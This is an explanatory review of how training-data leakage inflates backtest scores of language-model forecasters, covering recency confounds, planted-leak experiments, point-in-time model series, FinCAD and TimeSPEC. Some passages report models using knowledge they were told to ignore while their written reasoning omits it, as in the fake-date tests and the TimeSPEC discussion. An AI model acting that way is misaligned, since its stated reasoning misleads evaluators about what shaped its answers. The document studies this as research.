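A model's weights can't contain anything from after they were finished, so its release date is a firmer limit than its stated training cutoff. The release date is a hard limit for open-weight models, because users keep their own copies, but for models available only through a company's service it depends on the company not changing the weights under the same name. Paleka and colleagues say that most companies give a new version a new name. They also suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but as developers release models sooner after the cutoff, adding the buffer becomes nearly the same as using the release date.

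If a question resolves after a model's release date, the model can't have learned the outcome in training, but it may still have learned from information published after the as-of date. Suppose the as-of date is 1 March, the release date 1 June and the resolution date 1 July. The training text could include news from March to May that makes the outcome much easier to predict. To exclude this news too, the as-of date has to come after the end of the training text.

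Testing only on events after a model's release limits the number of questions. A tester in December 2026 who compares models released in January, June and October can use only events since October for all three, so horizons are short and outcomes are few. FutureSearch estimates that backtests of current models can reach back a few months, and that testing on events from a year or more ago would require an older generation of models.

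Continual updating would remove even this short period. If a company kept training a model on the news, the model's knowledge would have no fixed cutoff, and it could not be backtested, just as a human trader cannot. Smaller updates, such as fine-tuning to fix bugs, could already add later facts to a model without changing its name, though FutureSearch has never seen this in its tests. With continual updating, backtesters would need frozen copies of models, or models trained only on text from before a known date, such as those in *DatedGPT* (2026).

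## Measuring how much leakage inflates a score

Testers who have to use questions from before a model's release need to know how much leakage improved the score. They usually compare the model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later questions. If the model did clearly better on the earlier ones, they conclude that it had learned some of the outcomes.

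However, a model can show the same gap without any leakage. Suppose its training text ends in December 2025. It has fairly recent news for a question that resolves in January 2026, but for one that resolves in July, its newest information is seven months old, so its forecasts will tend to be worse. This effect, which Zhang and Stadie call recency, is legitimate because it involves no knowledge of the outcomes, but it depends on the same cutoff date as leakage.

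### Clean models that fail the check

Zhang and Stadie tried the check on questions where it should have found nothing. They took resolved questions from the archive of ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and for each of five leading models kept only those that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. This left 332 to 767 questions per model. They scored each forecast against the crowd's, then split each model's questions at the median resolution date.

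Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) scored significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester with only these scores would have suspected leakage in all four. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but its cutoff was the latest, so its questions covered the shortest period. When all five models received only questions from March to July 2026, every gap was 0.017 or less and none was significant. The size of the gap seems to depend mainly on the length of the period the questions cover.

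Zhang and Stadie also take this as evidence that the stated cutoffs are right. That is only partly convincing, because a comparison that starts in March 2026 can't show whether a developer stated a 2024 cutoff a few months too early. Some of the original gaps could still contain a little leakage.

The same problem affects the gap that Li and colleagues found between nine models' scores on questions from before and after their cutoffs. Human forecasters' scores showed that the two groups of questions were about equally hard, but those scores can't show how much of the gap came from recency.

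### Why more questions don't help

Let *g* be the time from the training cutoff to a question's resolution date, so that *g* is negative for questions the model may have seen answered. Let *m*(*g*) be the model's average Brier score on such questions, which the tester can measure. Let *m*₀(*g*) be its honest score, the one it would have earned from legitimate information alone, and *L*(*g*) the amount by which leakage lowers the score. Then

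*m*(*g*) = *m*₀(*g*) − *L*(*g*),

where *L*(*g*) is at least zero before the cutoff and exactly zero after it. The inflation *B* is the average of *L*(*g*) over the questions from before the cutoff.

The tester observes *m* but neither of the terms on the right. Before the cutoff, the honest score could be anywhere from the measured score, which would mean no leakage, to 1, the worst possible Brier score. Zhang and Stadie prove that the data are consistent with every value of *B* from 0 to the average of 1 − *m*(*g*). If the measured score is 0.15, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. For any *t* between 0 and 1, the honest score could be *m* + *t*(1 − *m*) and the leakage *t*(1 − *m*). Their difference is always *m*, so no measurement of *m* can show which *t* is right. Testing more questions gives a more precise estimate of the measured score but doesn't narrow the interval.

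Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage, because the model might have scored worse on the earlier questions without leakage.

The top of the interval is implausible because it requires a model that, without leakage, would have been certain and wrong every time. A tester who assumes that the leak-free forecasts would be at least as good as always answering 50 percent can cap the leak-free score at 0.25 and the inflation at 0.10. That assumption comes from outside the data, but some such assumption is unavoidable.

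Lopez-Lira and colleagues had proved a similar result for individual answers, showing that they could come from skill or from memory. Zhang and Stadie's theorem covers average scores and adds recency as a third explanation. It also implies that separating these explanations requires some independent evidence of what the score before the cutoff would be without leakage.

### What a partial memory is worth

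A model doesn't have to remember an outcome perfectly to benefit from it. Suppose that its honest forecast is *h*, the outcome is *y* (1 or 0), and leakage pulls the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome:

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*.

The remaining error is *p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*). Writing *b* for the honest Brier score, (*h* − *y*)², the new score is (1 − *w*)²*b*. Leakage has therefore improved the score by

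*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b*(2*w* − *w*²).

For example, if the honest forecast for an event that happened was 0.3 and *w* = 0.5, the forecast rises to 0.65 and the Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.1225. That improvement of 0.3675 is 75 percent of the 0.49 that a perfect forecast would have gained. Even *w* = 0.1 yields 19 percent of the largest possible gain, because the score squares the error, so the first small correction to a large error lowers it most.

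The formula also implies that leakage improves scores most on surprising outcomes that the training text covered well. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, *b* would be 0.01, and even perfect knowledge of the outcome could improve the score by no more than that. The number of questions whose answers may have leaked is a poor guide to the inflation, since most of them may have been easy.

Partial leakage improves the score disproportionately because the error is squared. On tests that count correct answers, such as programming problems, the gain is proportional to the leakage. If a model would solve a problem with probability *p*₀ without leakage, and reproduces a memorised solution with probability *w*, its success rate rises by *w*(1 − *p*₀), which is proportional to *w*.

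The formula also assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast towards the true outcome. It doesn't cover cases such as a model that learned from later news that a merger was planned, but not that it then collapsed.

### Bringing in outside evidence

Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to estimate the inflation and one way to detect leakage without measuring it.

Without leakage, a model's accuracy should change gradually with the date on which questions resolved. But the model can only have memorised outcomes from before its training cutoff, so leakage makes accuracy drop suddenly there. If the average Brier score is 0.15 for questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.21 for those that resolved just after, the difference of 0.06 estimates how much leakage improved scores near that date. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

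This method assumes that the stated cutoff date is right and that nothing else, such as the mix of questions, changes abruptly at the cutoff. It can miss leakage because the training text may contain few reports about the last weeks before the cutoff. The jump is also smaller if some outcomes just after the cutoff were already practically settled, as when polls before an election are decisive.

The jump applies only to questions near the cutoff. To correct a whole backtest, the tester has to guess how accuracy without leakage changed over the earlier months. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for one version of GPT-4o on programming problems, the correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172 depending on the curve and period they used, so they did not report a corrected score.

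A tester can estimate the inflation by also running a matched clean model, one whose cutoff is earlier than all the questions. That model's change in score between the earlier and later questions can't come from leakage, so the tester subtracts it from the tested model's change. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose by 0.094 between questions from late 2024, which its training text covered, and later ones. The score of GPT-5.1, whose cutoff came before both groups, rose by only 0.006, so the estimated inflation of DeepSeek's score on the 2024 questions is about 0.09.

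This estimate is right only if, without leakage, both models' accuracy would have changed by the same amount. The models can differ in accuracy, but a much weaker clean model may gain so little from fresh information that the estimate counts the stronger model's gain from it as leakage. In one comparison, replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055. If the clean model's accuracy fades faster than the other's would without leakage, the estimate will be too low. Testers can look for such mismatches by comparing the two models on questions from after both cutoffs, though similar results there don't prove that the models would have matched earlier.

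In a **paraphrase probe**, the tester rewords each question several times, averages the model's forecasts, and checks whether the average forecast *p* correlates with the remaining error, *y* − *p*, where *y* is the outcome. For a well-calibrated model without leakage, the two are uncorrelated. If leakage pulls forecasts part of the way to the outcome, both *p* and *y* − *p* are higher when the answer is yes, so the correlation is positive.

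This method can't measure the inflation, because the signal grows and then shrinks as leakage pulls the forecasts closer to the answer. If leakage makes every forecast exactly right, no error remains and the model looks the same as a clean one. Overconfidence, which is common in language models, also pushes the correlation below zero, so the tester has to recalibrate the forecasts on questions known to be clean. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on real questions, the result depended on how they recalibrated, and the method failed a stability test they had set in advance.

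### Planting leaks on purpose

To test these methods where the true inflation was known, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words). They mixed into this text invented news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. One copy read versions that stated the outcomes, and the other read the same documents with the outcomes removed, so its training was equally recent but didn't leak the answers. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

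The leaky copy did no better than the clean one on questions without documents. One document per question improved the leaky copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This agrees with the prediction that leakage matters most where the honest forecast was poor. But a single value of *w* overstated the gain on the hardest questions, where the pull was only about 0.16, against around 0.5 on the easier ones.

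Looking for a jump in scores correctly identified when the leak began. The leaky copy's scores jumped by 0.052 in April 2026, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy, and the same test at a false cutoff 120 days earlier showed no sign of leakage. But the true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question, less than half the jump.

Part of the excess arose because 83 percent of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaky copy learned to lean towards "no" on every question. This did little harm to its scores before April, when few answers were "yes", but worsened them afterwards, when more than a third were. We can't tell from a jump alone whether leakage improved scores before the cutoff or worsened them afterwards. Ordinary training text is more varied than the planted documents, so a real model would probably lean less.

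Because planting documents in a finished model is different from leakage during its original training, Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch with benchmark questions inserted. Sixteen copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points and 256 copies by 40. This confirms that repetition inflates scores, but the questions had no dates, so the experiment could not test whether the methods can separate leakage from recency.

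### Results on leading models

The methods detected little leakage in recent models, but they could have missed a fair amount. Zhang and Stadie compared four models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no significant jump at any of the four models' own cutoffs. The comparison models had cutoffs in January 2026, so they might have learned many of the same outcomes, which would make leakage harder to detect.

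A cleaner comparison was possible for GPT-5.5 because ForecastBench had stored forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, made before the questions resolved. Relative to these, GPT-5.5's scores jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95 percent confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the same analysis at dates with no cutoff gave jumps of up to 0.048. The evidence that GPT-5.5 had some leakage is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the experiment with planted documents suggests that a jump may overstate the gain on each question.

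They then compared five models with GPT-5, chosen from two candidates because its scores on clean questions were closer to those of the five models. All five had scored 0.006 to 0.060 better on the earlier questions. After they subtracted GPT-5's change, the estimates of inflation ranged from −0.034 to +0.020, and none was significantly positive. However, the comparison could reliably detect only inflation of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, which is more than sixteen planted documents per question had produced.

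The jump method did find leakage where other evidence already pointed to it, in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with known publication dates. Relative to models trained later, GPT-4o's solve rate was 9 percentage points higher on problems published before its cutoff than on those published after it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference was 9.5 points. Neither model showed a significant jump at any other date. Claude's result became marginal once the comparison accounted for problem difficulty.

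### Asking for the outcome without the evidence

A tester can also measure how strongly a model recalls each outcome and check whether its forecasts are better where recall is stronger. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes such a test. The researchers give the model a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the researchers call the sum of the probabilities of "up" and "down" Lookahead Propensity. It is near 1 if the model is very likely to answer "up" or "down" and near 0 if it is very likely to answer "unknown".

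For example, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan on 28 July 2020 to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318 percent the next day. When asked for the direction of Kodak's shares on 29 July without the loan headline, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest shows the model the headline and asks whether it is good news, a correct answer could therefore come from understanding the headline or from remembering the price.

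The researchers tested Llama, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, on 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The model rated each headline good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then fitted a regression for the next day's return, in percent, which included

0.141 × rating + 0.162 × rating × propensity,

along with a separate term for propensity and adjustments for each company and date. A good rating therefore predicted a return 0.141 points higher than a neutral one if the model recalled nothing about the day, and 0.303 points higher if it was sure of the direction. They interpret the significant positive second coefficient as a sign of leakage.

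In the paper's model, *L* is how much of the outcome the forecaster has memorised and γ is how far it uses that memory when it reads a headline. Leakage then multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − γ*L*)², which is the earlier factor for a partial memory with *w* = γ*L*. The regression can show that γ is above zero but doesn't estimate its size.

Llama had memorized many outcomes. The direction it recalled without seeing any news predicted returns only in the half of the sample with the highest propensity. Average propensity reached about 0.88 in 2020 and fell to nearly zero in 2024, after the cutoff.

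It is less certain that this memory improved the headline ratings. The days a model remembers tend to have heavy news and larger price moves, so a correct rating would predict a larger return even without leakage. The mathematical argument also assumes a forecast on the same scale as the outcome, but a rating of good or bad doesn't include the size of the expected move. In 2024, when the model remembered nothing, a good rating predicted a return 0.436 points higher than a neutral one, a larger gap than on the best-remembered days before the cutoff.

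In 2024 the second coefficient was no longer significant, as the researchers had expected. But propensity was so close to zero on every day of that year that the regression had almost nothing to measure.

They repeated the test on 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020, with the model predicting each company's investment spending two quarters later. Llama recalled far less about spending than about share prices, with a propensity below 0.2 for 96 percent of the calls. The sign of leakage was weaker but still significant. When propensity was one standard deviation higher, the predictive effect of the model's rating was about 12 percent larger, compared with 32 percent for share prices. The method works with any model whose word probabilities are available, and it is most useful for deciding which parts of a backtest to distrust.

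### Changing only the date

A simpler test gives a model the same economic data twice with different dates. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) asked three open-weight models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) to forecast US interest rates, inflation and GDP growth a year ahead. One prompt might say that today is 15 May 2005, give the current interest rate, growth and inflation, and ask for the interest rate in May 2006. It also tells the model not to use any other knowledge from after 15 May 2002. The second prompt gives the same figures and the same 2002 limit, but says that today is 15 February 2030.

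A model that obeyed the limit would use only the figures and some general economics, so its forecasts should be about the same for both dates. If they differ, the real date has probably led the model to use information it was supposed to ignore. The three-year gap before the forecast date is meant to exclude recent background knowledge. A second version of the test removes the gap, so the model may use everything up to the real date. This version also detects what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias, the advantage of having detailed background information about past events. Context bias is closely related to recency, because a model in real use gradually loses that advantage after its release.

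The test used 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and 100 forecasts for each date, real and fake. All three models failed both versions for all three economic series, even after a strict correction for testing many dates.

The forecasts made with the real and fake dates differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The November 2008 figures were 0.8 percent growth, 3.7 percent inflation and a 1 percent interest rate. With the real date, the models mostly identified the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts for all three series. With the fake date, they emphasized the risk of inflation more. DeepSeek's explanations for the real date often didn't mention any forbidden events, even though its forecasts changed with the date.

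Failing the test with the three-year gap doesn't prove that a model used the outcome. In the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read, the models mostly drew on events between the limit and the forecast date, such as the financial stress before November 2008, which an ordinary backtest would allow. Clear references to later events were rare. In one, from the version without the gap, Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 when forecasting as of August 2008.

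A model might also respond to the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the limit to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the fake date up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, and some of Qwen3's depended on the month, but in most cases they changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a backtest was free of leakage either, because a model could use the same later information in both sets of forecasts.

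The test doesn't measure how much any of this improves a score. Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that forecasts made under a fake date might be a cleaner backtest, because the model would have no real date to link to what it memorized. That would require a model that passed the version of the test with the three-year gap, and none of the three models did.

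## Building models that do not know the outcomes

A point-in-time model is trained only on text from before the as-of date, so it cannot recall what happened later, however a tester words the question. Because a backtest usually has many as-of dates, researchers train a series of models, one per year, and give each question to the latest model whose training text ends before the question's as-of date.

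### Yearly series of models

Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues published an early series of such models in *Time Machine GPT* (2024). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on similar models for historical Polish, describes the series as twelve models, each the size of the smallest GPT-2 model. They were trained on old versions of Wikipedia articles and on news, and could only continue a text, not follow instructions.

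Larger series of models followed. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two models for every year from 1999 to 2024: ChronoGPT, which writes text, and ChronoBERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers for a separate forecasting formula. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these series, PIT-4B, in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*.

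| Series | Cutoffs | Size of each model | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Machine GPT | 2011–2022 | GPT-2 small | Wikipedia and news |
| ChronoGPT | 1999–2024 | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, then 65 billion more |
| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion parameters | About 100 billion tokens per model |
| PIT-4B | 2013–2024 | 4 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens, in date order |

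A developer can train every yearly model from scratch, as with DatedGPT, or train one model on text in date order and save a copy at the end of each year, as with ChronoGPT and PIT-4B. Saving copies avoids repeating the early training, but the copies from early years are trained on much less text. Text from before 2000 is so scarce that the first ChronoBERT had to be trained on the same 7 billion tokens dozens of times.

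### How later facts still get in

A training set with a cutoff date excludes later text only if the dates used to filter it are reliable. *DatedGPT* dates each web page by the day Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies much of the web, copied it. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016. Publication dates are less safe, because publishers can edit a page without changing its date. He et al. filtered their text by publication date, so their cutoff depends on how reliable those dates are.

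Researchers usually check for leaks by comparing how well a model predicts text from before and after its cutoff, since text about unfamiliar events should be harder to predict. For the DatedGPT model with a 2020 cutoff, headlines about listed companies became steadily harder to predict after 2020, and the models with other cutoff years showed the same pattern.

This check can miss leaks because a few leaked facts barely change an average over a large body of text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that some later facts leaked into Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff. Yet the model needs 41 percent more bits to encode text from after its cutoff than text from before it, almost the same increase as for the ordinary model Llama 3.1 8B at its own cutoff.

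Later knowledge can also enter after the main training. Developers teach a model to follow instructions by training it further on sample questions and answers, usually written by people or modern language models. Kelly and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, screen about 742,000 ready-made examples, and kept 89 percent of them. But they prompted it to judge whether a fact could become outdated, not whether anyone knew it at the cutoff. The prompt's examples of acceptable text include a statement about a feature of React 18, a programming tool released in 2022. The 2013 model could therefore learn facts from 2022, although such facts probably wouldn't help it predict share prices.

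DatedGPT instead used a modern model to write questions and answers from each year's own documents. A program then rejected any that used words missing from the source document, apart from connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This is stricter, but the model could still use the document's words to make a claim the document doesn't make. For example, an article from October 2016 might contain "Trump", "won" and "the election", which is enough to write that Trump won the election. A modern model also chose the documents and could have preferred ones that later proved important.

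### What a dated model gives up

The results of Kelly and colleagues suggest that avoiding leakage sacrifices more performance than the "very little" they report. On seven tests of common sense and reading, the 2024 version of their model, PIT-4B, averaged 58.1 percent, well ahead of ChronoGPT at 48.9 percent. But Google's Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size as PIT-4B, averaged 69.2 percent, and a version of Gemma 3 with a quarter of the parameters averaged 58.5 percent. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, PIT-4B scored 54.4 percent and the larger Gemma 3 scored 81.8 percent.

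The cutoff itself seems to lower scores only slightly. On a similar set of tests, the DatedGPT models averaged 39.4 percent with a 2013 cutoff and 41.8 percent with a 2024 one. The models are weak mainly because they are small and had limited training. Bigger budgets could partly fix this for recent cutoffs, but they could not increase the amount of text written before 2000.

A model with weaker general ability doesn't always make weaker forecasts. In a test by He and colleagues, ChronoBERT converted each day's news about a company into numbers, and a regression fitted on earlier months used them to predict the next day's return. From 2008 to 2023, a portfolio that bought the shares with the highest predicted returns and sold those with the lowest had about the same Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) as one built with Meta's much larger Llama 3.1. The researchers concluded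 that leakage was modest in this task.

Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative because it holds the design constant. The DatedGPT paper compares models' ratings of 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares. In the clean test, the previous year's model rated each headline. In the leaky test, the 2024 model rated them all. The table gives the increase in next-day return, in hundredths of a percentage point, associated with a one-standard-deviation better rating, and the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that followed the ratings.

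| Model | Clean test | Leaky test |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned to follow instructions | 28.3 (Sharpe 3.20) | 33.0 (3.65) |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 (3.37) | 32.7 (3.52) |
| Llama 2 7B | – | 35.3 (4.01) |
| Gemma 3 4B | – | 26.9 (3.91) |

Leakage therefore seems to have raised the predictive effect by 17 percent for DatedGPT and 10 percent for PIT-4B. The paper emphasises a larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 hundredths of a point for DatedGPT, which measures how well the difference between the leaky and the clean rating predicts returns. But the difference between two clean, imperfect ratings could also predict returns, because each would be right about some news that the other got wrong. The gap between the two tests is a better guide to how much leakage inflated the effect.

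Kelly and colleagues, however, built monthly portfolios from news between 2014 and May 2020 and found that models trained without later text did at least as well as copies trained on the whole period. They suggest that training on later text changes how a model represents news without making the model more useful for predicting returns. The difference could also be partly luck, because the test covers little more than six years of monthly results.

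These results describe small models, but a tester usually wants to judge a different system. If a firm plans to trade with an agent built on a leading model, testing a model with 4 billion parameters gives little evidence of that agent's skill. Yearly cutoffs add another mismatch. For an as-of date in November 2020, the latest safe model has training data that ends in December 2019, so it lacks almost a year of news that a live system might have had. The DatedGPT researchers propose their models as tools for measuring leakage, much like the clean models that serve as statistical controls, and not as replacements for leading models. Dated training also doesn't prevent search results from revealing outcomes, so a system that reads the web still needs a frozen archive.

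### Look-Ahead-Bench

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) tested whether ordinary models lose their advantage after the period they were trained on. Language-model agents chose monthly weights for five shares (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla) in two six-month periods. The periods look well matched, since holding the five shares returned 25.3 percent in April to September 2021 and 24.8 percent in July to December 2024. The point-in-time models, called Pitinf, are commercial products with a stated effective cutoff of January 2020. The table shows returns relative to holding the shares, in percentage points.

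| Strategy | 2021 period | 2024 period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

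Leakage would explain why the ordinary models made large gains in 2021 that disappeared in 2024. But the random strategy, which uses no knowledge of outcomes, also did 10.3 points worse in 2024, so the two periods differed more than the returns from holding the shares suggest. Each result rests on six monthly decisions about five shares, all in large technology-related companies that tend to move together.

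The DeepSeek result is particularly hard to interpret. Benhenda gives the model's training cutoff as July 2024, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* puts it at about December 2024. If the later date is right, the training text also covered the second period, and the model's poor result there counts against the memory explanation.

Benhenda also argues that larger ordinary models did worse in 2024 because they had stronger false expectations, yet Llama 70B beat Llama 8B by more than seven points. The Pitinf models held steady, but they are proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect their training text. Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept and recommends testing at least 20 to 30 shares from several sectors over four or more periods.

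### Subtracting the memory

Some methods try to keep a model's memory out of its forecast without changing its weights. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) presents FinCAD, which tries to do this while the model writes its answer.

FinCAD computes the scores behind the model's next-word probabilities twice. The first prompt contains the share's recent price data. The second leaves the data out and tells the model to recall what it knows about the company on that date. The adjusted score for each word is

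(1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory,

where α sets how strongly to subtract the memory. Suppose the choice is between "buy" and "sell". With the data the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, which gives "buy" a probability of 73 percent. From memory they are 3.0 and 0.5. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 and 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability of "buy" falls to 38 percent.

Before each decision, FinCAD sets α by prompting the model to state whether the share rose or fell after that date. If the model is more confident than usual for that company, α rises. If it is equally confident on every date, its confidence probably just reflects a general bias in the company's favour, and α stays low.

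The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. Each simulated trader started with $100,000 and could hold one share or cash. For 2010 to 2020, which every model's training covered, FinCAD cut the final value by an average of 19 percent for Phi-4, 45 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and 67 percent for Starling-7B. For Llama 3.1 8B the average rose by 26.5 percent, mainly because its Apple result more than doubled. In 2025, after every model's cutoff, Phi-4's results didn't change and Qwen's rose by 1.8 percent, so FinCAD affected these two models mostly in the period they could have memorized.

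A lower return is not enough to conclude that FinCAD removed leakage. Without FinCAD, Qwen earned less than a trader who held the share, for all five companies. On Nvidia, Qwen ended with $1.09 million without FinCAD and $237,000 with it, against $1.38 million from holding the share. All five shares rose greatly in that decade, so anything that made Qwen hold cash more often would have cut its returns, even if it removed no leakage. On six smaller companies, FinCAD raised average returns for three of the five models.

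A better test is whether corrected backtests rank models more like live results do. Across eleven models trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the average rank correlation between results for 2010 to 2020 and for 2025 rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.55 when the researchers instead hid company names, and to 0.48 when they told the models more firmly to forget. But FinCAD's improvement vanished when they left out one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

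FinCAD can weaken a memory even when it never appears in the model's written reasoning, which an instruction to forget can't reliably do. It only affects memories that the recall prompt brings out, and Li and colleagues say the removal is partial. It can also damage other abilities. Changes in average accuracy on five general tests ranged from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 4.3, and DeepSeek-7B lost 21 points on school mathematics problems. The method needs the model's scores for individual words, which many commercial services don't provide.

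### Checking every claim in a rationale

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents TimeSPEC, which checks the claims in a model's written reasoning. The model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervising program splits the reasons into claims and looks up when each became public. If any claim became public after the cutoff date, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the supervisor also checks. The model then makes its final forecast from only the question and the approved claims.

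To measure leakage, the researchers weight each claim by how much it moved the forecast. Suppose a model forecasting as of 1 March 2026 starts with a 60 percent chance that growth will exceed 1.5 percent. Its forecast is 70 percent with only the claim that GDPNow stood at 3.0 percent, 40 percent with only the claim that employment fell in February, and 46 percent with both. The GDPNow claim adds 10 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 8. The jobs claim subtracts 20 or 24, an average of 22. A claim's average effect over all possible orders is its Shapley value. The jobs claim is leaked, because BLS published it on 6 March, and it accounts for 22 of the 30 points of movement, so the leakage rate is 73 percent.

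Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs. Each cell gives the leakage rate, then the Brier score.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
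| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

TimeSPEC kept most of the improvement from search for Qwen and about half for Kimi, while removing most of the visible leakage. For Claude, search barely improved the score. On 827 questions from after the models' cutoffs, whose answers the models couldn't have memorised, leakage rates were 17 to 19 percent with search alone and 3 to 4 percent with TimeSPEC. TimeSPEC is therefore a useful filter for search results.

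Its effect on memory is much less certain. The last step receives only approved claims, but the model that turns them into a probability has the same weights as before and may have memorized the outcome. Zhang and colleagues' claim that no unchecked knowledge can influence the final answer may therefore be wrong. The leakage rate can't detect this problem because it counts only written claims. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, models showed signs of leakage even when their written reasoning appeared free of it.

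In a harder test, Qwen had to forecast, as of 1 December 2019, how five shares from the same industry would rank by return over the next six months, which included the start of the pandemic. The model scored 0.704 with only an instruction to respect the date, 0.724 with date-filtered search and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, where random ranking averages 0.5. Zhang and colleagues present 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. That score could also reflect some remaining memory of the outcomes, since 12 percent of the weight behind those forecasts still came from leaked claims. On 100 US Supreme Court cases, where earlier rulings provide plenty of legitimate evidence, the model scored 0.818 with TimeSPEC and 0.815 with only the instruction.

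The researchers acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge but does not remove it from the model. They suggest training on timestamped text as one way to keep the model from learning it.

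## Choosing questions after their answers are known

A backtest can leak information about the answers even when the frozen archive and the model's training text contain nothing from after the as-of date, because the tester chose the questions in the present. If that choice depended on how events turned out, a forecaster can learn something about the answer from the question's inclusion in the test. Even a forecaster that infers nothing from this will get a misleading score.

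### Questions that resolved early

Suppose we have 1,000 questions, each about whether a different event will happen within ten years. An event that hasn't happened yet has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, so the correct forecast for each question is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A question resolves as Yes as soon as its event happens, but it can't resolve as No until the ten years are over.

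| When the tester collects resolved questions | Yes | No | Share of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| After 5 years | 410 | 0 | 100% |
| After 10 years | 651 | 349 | 65% |

After one year, the honest forecaster has a Brier score of 0.12 on the resolved questions, while one who always answers 100 percent has a perfect score of 0. After ten years, the honest forecaster scores 0.23 and the other scores 0.35, so the early test ranked them in the wrong order.

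A question can also resolve early as No. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a tester in 2025 could include the question as resolved. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knew the test was run in 2025 could rule out Yes without knowing anything about her health. The question would be fair in a test run in December 2026, because by then the tester could know either answer.

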